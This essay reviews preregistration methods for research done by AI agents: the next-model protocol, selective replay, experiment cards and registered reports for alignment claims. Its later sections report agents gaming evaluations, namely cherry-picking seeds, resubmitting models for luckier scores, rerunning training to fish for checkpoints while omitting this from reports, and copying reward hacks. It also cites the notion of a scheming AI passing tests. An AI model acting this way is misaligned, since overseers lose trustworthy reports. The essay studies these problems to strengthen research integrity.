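Preregistration works best if researchers cannot know the result when they file the plan. This is still true of a clinical trial in which an agent does the analysis, because the researchers still have to treat the patients and wait for the outcomes. The protection is weaker if the data already exist, as with a public survey, or if a language model can produce them on demand. A researcher could have an agent try 50 analyses in a morning, register the one with the best result and then run it again. People could always register a plan after seeing the results, but each analysis they tried used to take hours or days of work.

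The economist John Horton and colleagues saw little benefit in registering an experiment with AI agents that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro (2026), who quotes them in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Vaccaro compares these experiments with systematic reviews of published studies, where registration has become widely accepted even though the data are also freely available beforehand.

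Experiments that take little effort to run make it more tempting to search for a favourable result, and they also make it easier to search first and register later. Two recent proposals try to address this. One prevents the decisive run until after registration, and the other lets the agent search and then measures how much the search affected the result.

### Preregistering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes the first of these, a protocol for research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts.

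Suppose Omar wants to show that a diet programme works. He gives a model each participant's food diary for the day before the programme and the day after, and asks on which day the person ate fewer calories. He finds no effect with his first prompt. He then rewords it, changes the format of the answers and adjusts the temperature (how random the model's output is) until enough of the answers pick the second day. Anyone who reruns his final prompt on the same model will get much the same result, so the finding will seem reproducible.

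Under the protocol, Omar would do the following:

1. Settle the procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as he likes.
2. Register the exact prompts, settings, rules for unusable answers and statistical test, together with a description of the future models that will qualify.
3. Wait until a company releases the first model that fits the description.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

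Omar cannot adjust his prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, and a prompt that gets the answer he wants from one model may not get it from the next. The description of qualifying models has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and it should cover what happens if a company launches a new family of models. If the description is vague, Omar could dismiss an inconvenient model as unsuitable and wait for a better one.

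Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days on which nobody had tried to change what people ate. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings, called configurations, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as having "hacked" a model if the share of answers Omar would want was at least three percentage points above the true figure. They then checked whether the same configuration also hacked the next model to come out.

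| Task | True figure | Threshold for a hack | Hacks followed by a newer model | Hacks that failed on the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did an AI write this review? | 0% | 3% | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Was the second day lower in calories? | 50% | 53% | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Most of these comparisons were retrospective, so the researchers also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on Grok.

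A hack can fail to carry over to another model because it was a fluke. On the diary task, tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. By a count from Thomas and colleagues' results, about 25% of all usable results on this task reached the threshold, and 27% of the hacks carried over. A configuration that had hacked one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to hack the next.

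In one sense this is the ideal outcome, because Omar's search gained him nothing. But it also means that the 73% depends heavily on the low threshold. With 100 pairs, a result must reach about 59% to be significant at the 5% level. Only two results on the diary task were that high, and neither carried over. On the peer-review task, 26% of the hacks carried over, compared with about 12% of all results that reached the threshold, so some configurations seem to have had a lasting effect.

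A more cunning researcher could register the configuration that had worked best on the latest model, or most often on earlier ones. At least 60% of such hacks still failed. If Omar accepted models from only one company, which might resemble each other more, at least half of the hacks failed, though some of those figures rest on very few cases. The researcher could also register several configurations separately and report whichever succeeded. If each had an independent 27% chance of carrying over, five registrations would give about an 80% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues rely on registries such as AsPredicted to discourage this.

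Waiting for a better model would not have the same effect. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher who had not committed to one configuration could have tried them all until one worked.

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether real effects survive the protocol, since it would be useless if it made every result disappear. They resampled the food diaries to create datasets in which the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. They then compared how often an effect found with one model appeared again with the next model and how often it appeared again when they repeated the measurement with the same model. They found no clear difference at any effect size. They could not run this test on the peer reviews, all of which they assumed were written by humans.

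The researcher has to wait for the next qualifying model. For someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the mean wait would have been 14.5 days and the median 10.3 days, much less than the months a registered report can spend in review. The wait would be longer for a researcher who accepted models from only one company, and it will grow if companies release models less often.

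The evidence comes from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each and uses fixed thresholds instead of p-values. The protocol also depends on a new model producing new measurements. If Omar has already collected memory scores and an agent has found a regression that makes them significant, the next model will get the same p-value when it runs the same code. Thomas and colleagues want autonomous research systems to adopt the protocol whenever they use a language model to produce or label data, but it would not stop those systems from p-hacking an existing dataset.

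### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues address that second case. Their method relies on being able to restart an agent from the same prompt, with no memory of its first attempt, and see what it does with slightly different data. A human researcher can't start afresh in this way, because they would remember the dataset.

Suppose Omar gives an agent his data on the memory course, and it reports that the course improved delayed recall, with p = 0.03. If the agent would have chosen delayed recall whatever the data looked like, the p-value means what it says. If it chose delayed recall because the result was significant, the p-value is too low. The selection multiplier, written λ, measures how far the choice depended on the result. It is the probability that the agent chooses this analysis when the p-value is as low as the one reported, divided by the probability that it chooses this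 analysis at all:

λ = Pr(chosen | p ≤ 0.03) / Pr(chosen),

where the vertical bar means "given that", and both probabilities assume that the course has no effect.

A reader of Omar's report sees only the analysis that the agent chose. The reader therefore needs to know how often a chosen analysis would have a p-value this low if the course did nothing. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one event given another to the probability the other way round, gives the answer:

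Pr(p ≤ 0.03 | chosen) = Pr(p ≤ 0.03) × Pr(chosen | p ≤ 0.03) / Pr(chosen) = 0.03 × λ.

The first term on the right is 0.03 because that is how often a valid p-value is 0.03 or lower when there is no effect. The other two terms together are λ, so the corrected p-value is the original multiplied by λ. If λ = 2.42, Omar's 0.03 becomes about 0.07, and his result is no longer significant.

Counting gives the same answer. Imagine 100,000 datasets in which the course does nothing. Delayed recall has a p-value of 0.03 or lower in 3,000 of them. Suppose the agent chooses to report delayed recall in 10,000 of the 100,000 datasets (10%), but in 726 of those 3,000 (24.2%). Then about 7% of its 10,000 reports about delayed recall would have a p-value of 0.03 or lower. If the agent had ignored the results when choosing, it would have reported delayed recall in only 300 of the 3,000 (10%), and the share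 would have been 3%.

Nobody has 100,000 datasets, so Gunsilius and colleagues draw many random subsamples from the one they have. They run the agent's original code on each subsample and sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original and those where it is higher. Then they restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds and count how often it picks the same analysis again. If the original p-value is u, and the agent picks the same analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a₀ of the others,

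corrected p-value = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

The multiplier of 2.42 comes from one of their examples, which uses the same immigration question as Alizadeh and colleagues. They asked Luna for a compelling finding on behalf of a group that favours immigration. Luna tried the same regression on six measures of support for the welfare state and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123). In its log, it described the comparison as a "breadth check", not a decision driven by results.

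In the replays, however, Luna picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. With these figures, the formula gives a corrected p-value of about 0.03, which is still significant. A finding can therefore survive the correction even if the agent selected it.

### How well replay works and what it assumes

In the simulated employment trials, 98% of Luna's own p-values were significant. After the correction, 5.1% were, which is almost exactly the rate a 5% test should have. Gunsilius and colleagues also took data from three published studies and gave each a fake treatment that could not have had any effect. In those data, the correction reduced the share of significant results from 97% to 5.9%.

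The correction makes it harder to detect real effects. When the researchers gave the imaginary programme a true effect on employment after 12 months, a test chosen in advance for that outcome did better at detecting it than an agent that explored the data and had its p-value corrected.

| True rise in employment | Significant with a test chosen in advance | Significant after replay |
|---|---|---|
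| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 50% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 88% |

This is a good argument for advance commitment when the researcher knows where to look. But the comparison favours the planned test, because whoever chose it already knew that employment after 12 months was the right outcome. A researcher who had registered psychological distress would have found an effect only by chance, while an exploring agent might still have noticed the effect on employment.

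The method depends on several assumptions:

- The p-value would have been valid if someone had chosen the analysis in advance. Replay corrects for selection, not for a badly designed test.
- The researcher wrote the prompt without using the data and did not change it after seeing results.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, so that a random subsample resembles a smaller version of the same study.
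- The agent's choices depend on the results in much the same way in a subsample as in the full dataset.
- The agent picks the same analysis often enough to count. In the simulated trials, it never picked the original analysis again in 19 of 99 cases, so there was no estimate, and the method treated those results as not significant.
- The agent describes its analysis accurately and can tell when two analyses are the same. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had a stronger model check this.

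The second assumption is the easiest to break. If Omar dislikes the first report and asks the agent to try again with "a more promising outcome", he has made a selection himself, and replaying the final prompt will not reveal it. Gunsilius and colleagues leave this human selection aside. One remedy would be to register the prompt and the agent's version before giving the agent the data. Omar would then commit to a way of choosing the analysis instead of the analysis itself. But this has the same weakness as registering any analysis of data that already exist, because he could have tried other prompts on the data before registering one.

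Replay also takes a lot of computing. The main simulation used 640 agent runs to check each finding, the immigration example used 1,000 and the minimum-wage example 3,000. Replay needs the original model to remain available, so a journal might not be able to check a finding years later.

The multiplier has to be estimated separately for each agent and task. On the minimum-wage data, the researchers asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna's multiplier was 1.72, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5's multiplier was 1.00, which indicates no sign of selection, and in 97% of its replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result. It sometimes recognised the data as coming from a famous study, but disguising the data made almost no difference. The same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the simulated trials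 that had no effects, so a multiplier of 1.00 on one dataset does not show that an agent will avoid selection on another.

### Registering experiments on AI agents

In some studies the AI agents are the subjects. Researchers might test whether agents show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. They have to choose the models, the wording, the settings and how to treat refusals, and another trial costs a few pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a simulated anchoring study. Depending on the version, the models seemed to show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse of what people do. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as proof that the effect was robust.

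Vaccaro's paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, offers a registration template for such experiments. Researchers using it register the exact version of each model, all the settings and the full text of every prompt, since small changes in wording can alter the results. If another model will score the answers, they register that model and its prompt too. If they plan to show that a result holds across several prompts or models, they have to list them all beforehand and report every one. The plan can have stages, provided that it includes the rule for moving between them. For example, researchers might plan to switch to harder questions if the agents get more than 90% right in a pilot.

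The most useful addition is a history of the pilot work. Researchers have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. A prompt that beat 14 others deserves less trust than the first one somebody wrote, even if both registrations are equally detailed. Unfortunately, nobody can check this history. Researchers confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but Vaccaro accepts that dishonest ones can lie. The next-model protocol could help, because the pilot history matters less if the decisive run uses a model released after registration. However, the protocol would suit only questions about models in general, not a study of one particular model.

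An AI system that designs and runs its own experiments can also write the registrations, but they have to be stored where it cannot edit them. One way to do this is with experiment cards. Before each run, the agent would fill in a dated card with the hypothesis, the analysis and the result that would count against the hypothesis, and the surrounding software would lock it. If the software refused to start a run without a card, the cards would also record the failures, which people who register their own studies can leave out. The agent could still choose an easy criterion or try an analysis somewhere the software doesn't monitor.

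A public registry of AI-generated hypotheses would apply the same idea to many systems at once. Thomas and colleagues suggest a similar registry, covering all preregistered analyses that use language models. Its main benefit would be to show readers how many other hypotheses were generated alongside the reported one, and how plausible they were. If a system generates hypotheses so indiscriminately that hardly any are true, most of its significant results will be false positives even if every test is conducted honestly, and an article describing one success would not reveal this. The registry would have to collect hypotheses automatically as the systems produced them, because a company that could choose which ones to submit would have a strong incentive to leave out the failures.

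## Judging AI-produced alignment research by criteria set in advance

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and AI agents have begun to do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to invent training methods for small language models. Each team had up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The agents documented 1,601 methods. Like a reader of Omar's study, anyone who wants to use the best of these may be seeing a result only because it looked good.

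### Why alignment is a hard case

Alignment researchers haven't agreed on what counts as deception the way cardiologists have agreed on what counts as a death. Chen, Wen and Kirchner call a model deceptive if, under pressure, it states something it privately knows to be false. This definition leaves out true answers worded to mislead, and applying it requires a way to find out what the model knows. "Reward hacking" usually means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, but researchers also disagree about its boundaries. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found no significant reward hacking by their agents, in the sense of hiding or misrepresenting experiments, but some of their collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was much the same as reward hacking.

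A good result may also look nothing like what experts expected. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent a week adjusting known methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97%, sometimes by routes the researchers had expected to fail. One successful idea, which the researchers describe as "alien", was to choose training examples partly by how well the weak model's labels fitted patterns inside the strong model. Registered-report reviewers, who judge whether a hypothesis is plausible, might have rejected it.

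Finally, many alignment claims are about systems that don't exist yet. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner came closer to testing claims about future systems by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

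### The argument for transfer

The argument for bringing preregistration into this field has four premises:

1. AI-produced results come from large searches.
2. A criterion outside the search's reach screens out results that look good only because of selection.
3. People can state such a criterion before the search begins.
4. Someone will enforce it.

Plenty of evidence shows that agents can search on a large scale. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and costly. Its example is AlphaEvolve, an agent that generates many candidate algorithms, keeps those with the highest scores and builds the next generation from them. In fields such as materials science, Google DeepMind treats the top scorers as leads that still need laboratory tests.

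Some agents search too little. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. A report from a single run like that involves little selection among results, but assessing selection means counting every run that could have led to the report. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

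The ten-fault study provides some of the evidence that a criterion can screen results when agents have no access to it. The researchers hid one set of test questions for each fault from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. If the methods had no effect beyond the tests the agents were optimising for, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times.

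An agent can still exploit a hidden test, because it learns something about the test from every score. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, and their agents cherry-picked random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. Capping submissions suppressed such tricks only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The best defence is to save one test for a single use at the end. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods, then examined the methods they chose with Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour. Nobody had used the Petri results to select anything, and models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault.

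Critics of the third premise can cite all the difficulties above. If researchers can't agree on what deception is, fixing a measure in advance may lead them to reward methods that satisfy its wording and reject a valuable surprise. However, they can specify the outcome and leave the method open, as in a software test. The "alien" method closed 75% of the gap on a measure chosen before anyone had thought of the method. If an agent looking for ways to reduce deception finds a way to detect it instead, the researchers can report the finding as exploratory and write a new plan to test it.

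This reply doesn't help where no agreed measure exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. People can then choose the judges and the procedure in advance, but they can't specify the answer they are looking for.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the argument. In the ten-fault study, software did much of the enforcing. Each agent had to describe its method before training and could not change the description after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared it with the description. The evaluation software would not score a method without the monitors' approval. These rules constrain the agent, but the organisation that runs it still decides what to publish. Leading medical journals had clear rules on outcome switching but left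 much of the checking to their readers.

Automated checks could enforce the criteria without taking much of anyone's time, but AI judges are not always reliable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the setup can produce very different verdicts. Even an accurate judge may not stop agents from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) had an AI reviewer examine 172 pieces of code that cheated on a faulty test, and it approved only one. Yet when other agents saw this code in a shared record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 of the 172 cheated as well. The agents in the ten-fault study also shared a record of their results. Automated checks would help most if a journal, regulator or customer had both the results and the power to refuse the work.

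Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI itself. The essay argues that the problem changes if the AI might be scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims. A scheming AI could meet any criterion based on results by submitting a method that passes every registered test but fails in situations nobody tested.

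### A Stage 1 plan for a claim about deception

Suppose an agent tests its new training method on one small model and reports that the method reduces deceptive answers. The agent's developers want to publish the finding as a registered report, so reviewers will assess the plan before the decisive test. Their Stage 1 plan might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Models trained with the method give fewer deceptive answers than models given the same amount of ordinary training. |
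| Measure | The share of 200 questions on which a model, given a reason to lie, contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly. An outside team writes the questions after the agent has handed over its final code. |
| Unseen models | Two models that the agent has never trained or tested, at least one of them four times as large as the model it worked on. The outside team chooses them. |
| Threshold | Averaged over both models, the share of deceptive answers is at least seven percentage points lower than in the controls. |
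| Controls | A copy of each model with the same amount of ordinary training. The test is void if these copies deceive on fewer than 20% of the questions, because there would be too little deception to reduce. |
| Side effects | The results must rule out a drop of more than five points in accuracy on plain questions, and a rise of more than five points in refusals to answer them. |
| Failure | Missing the threshold or either limit on side effects. The developers train each model once, using a random seed drawn after registration, and report the result whatever it is. |

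Asking each question plainly first helps to separate lies from ignorance. The limit on refusals stops a method from succeeding by teaching the model to say nothing. If the control models deceive on 40% of the questions, a useless method would reach the seven-point threshold by luck about 2% of the time, and one that truly lowers the rate by ten points would reach it about 81% of the time. (These figures treat the answers as independent and ignore chance differences between training runs.)

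The plan above has a stricter rule on side effects than the ten-fault study. Developers would have to show that any loss of ability was small, whereas in the study a method failed only if it clearly made the model less capable. With a few hundred questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. The winning methods all passed, although they scored lower on following instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner state that their rule excludes a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

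The real study otherwise resembles this plan. The agents developed their method for reducing deception using a model with 2 billion parameters, and the method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and on a hidden test with a different kind of incentive to deceive. But each agent described only its method, data and training settings in advance, and did not have to predict a result. The description prevented agents from rewriting their reasons afterwards, while the researchers' choice of tests determined what counted as success.

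A reviewer might object that the measure doesn't detect misleading but true answers. The developers could then add a second measure or narrow the claim to "contradicts itself less often under pressure". Either change would be easy to make at Stage 1, when nobody knows which version the method would pass. They could also require a model released after registration, as in the next-model protocol, to make the test harder to anticipate. No version of the plan would show whether the method works on much more capable models, and the developers should state this in the claim.

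### Why attempts must be counted

The plan gives a useless method a 2% chance of passing, but only if the developers test one method once. If they make 100 independent attempts with useless methods, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. The agents working on deception tried 163 methods, which would raise it to 96%. Attempts on the same questions are not fully independent, so the real figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because agents learn from their scores.

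Chen, Wen and Kirchner's monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score, which is far too much to attribute to luck. The researchers accept, though, that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates their figures somewhat.

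Developers who report the number of attempts can adjust for that number. They could raise the threshold, or keep it at seven points and require any method that passes to pass again on new questions.

| Rule | Chance that at least one of 100 useless methods passes | Chance that a method with a true ten-point effect passes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-point drop, once | 87% | 81% |
| 12.3-point drop, once | 2% | 25% |
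| Seven-point drop, then again on new questions | 4% | 66% |

The second test is the better choice here, and it adds little work because only the few methods that pass the first test need it. It works only if the developers cannot keep repeating it. The log of attempts should therefore cover every agent in the project, include abandoned runs and be stored where neither the agents nor the developers can edit it. Selective replay, which restarts an agent hundreds of times to estimate the effect of selection, could replace the second test but would take a lot of compute when every attempt means training a model.

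As with Omar's 20 separate hypotheses, attempts do less damage when each one tests a different idea than when they are reruns or slight variations of a single idea. If 10% of the 100 methods work, a method that passes once has about an 82% chance of being one of them.

### Two trials of AI-run research

Two groups have tested whether agents can carry out research from start to finish, and they defined success differently. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI compared agents' work with SDPO, a human-invented training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch then compared their improvement with SDPO's.

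On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for how much Sol's method slowed training and counting only the legitimate part of the improvement. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs to get luckier scores, in Fable's words "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

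The human result set the target before the agents began, but Owen and Bye had to decide how to treat the reruns after reviewing the submissions. That leaves some room for judgement, though Sol fell well short either way. The test also no longer measured invention in newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the technique without saying so.

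Kirgis and colleagues decided in advance who would judge the research, rather than setting a numerical criterion. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the "personas" that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data have changed in ways that could mislead a model. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus AI chips for experiments. Their goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, and they knew the conference's grading criteria from the start. Researchers who had co-written the original papers graded the results.

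The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, so their verdicts are less independent than blind reviews. But the organisers gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their unclear drafts, and both changes favoured the agents. Before the runs, twelve collaborators had recorded their predictions, and their median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%. Nearly all of them wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did all the engineering themselves.

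The main problem in these papers was poor design. The agents started with ambitious hypotheses, dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as substantive negative findings. A Stage 1 reviewer could have asked for a larger test before the agent ran it, but a time stamp would not have helped. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to stop the agents from writing up their work during the first 48 hours, but the agents still rushed, partly because another agent could lift the restriction.

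These results may soon be out of date. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the experimental computing. This is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' findings, because Sherburn set the problem and the scoring for the models, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

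### Registering AI safety experiments

Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, which predates these agents, proposes a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Researchers could use it to avoid repeating each other's failures, and automated researchers might one day learn from thousands of null results that no person has time to read.

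Scher nevertheless doubts that a registry is a good idea. Readers can learn little from a failed experiment unless the researchers were competent, so someone qualified would have to review the entries, and that might be a poor use of their time. Companies would keep some work private. Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish, and a visible gap in the registry, or a registered study that was never published, could help others find them. Scher suggests cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

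Agents have weakened Scher's worry that writing up failures would take too much effort, since those in the ten-fault study documented their methods before they knew which would fail. The objection about quality now looks stronger. A registry full of hasty negative findings like those in Kirgis and colleagues' trial could lead people to abandon ideas that nobody had tested properly.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want publishers to make preregistration compulsory for AI research. They argue that unreliable findings leave policymakers unsure which risks to prioritize and make it easier for companies to steer regulation. They also call for more publication of negative results and for larger samples, which are easier to get in AI than in medicine because most experiments need no volunteers. But their evidence comes mainly from other fields, where preregistration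 without review has a mixed record. A mandate could produce many vague plans, as Brodeur and colleagues warned in economics.

Some safety researchers already preregister voluntarily. Vaid's study of cheating consists of 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agent sessions. Before each experiment, Vaid stored a protocol in the project's files that fixed the sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave an expected range for each result. Vaid dated and explained any later amendments, and says the analysis pooling all the experiments came afterwards.

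The measure of cheating shows why such detail is useful. Software flagged suspicious code, and a language model that was not told which condition the code came from had to confirm each case. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. In the first experiment only 78% of the software's flags were correct, so Vaid revised the software, and in the next six experiments at least 99% were. Without a dated record, readers could not tell whether a change like this came before or after the results it affected. Readers cannot yet check the record, because Vaid plans to release the protocols only when a journal publishes the article.
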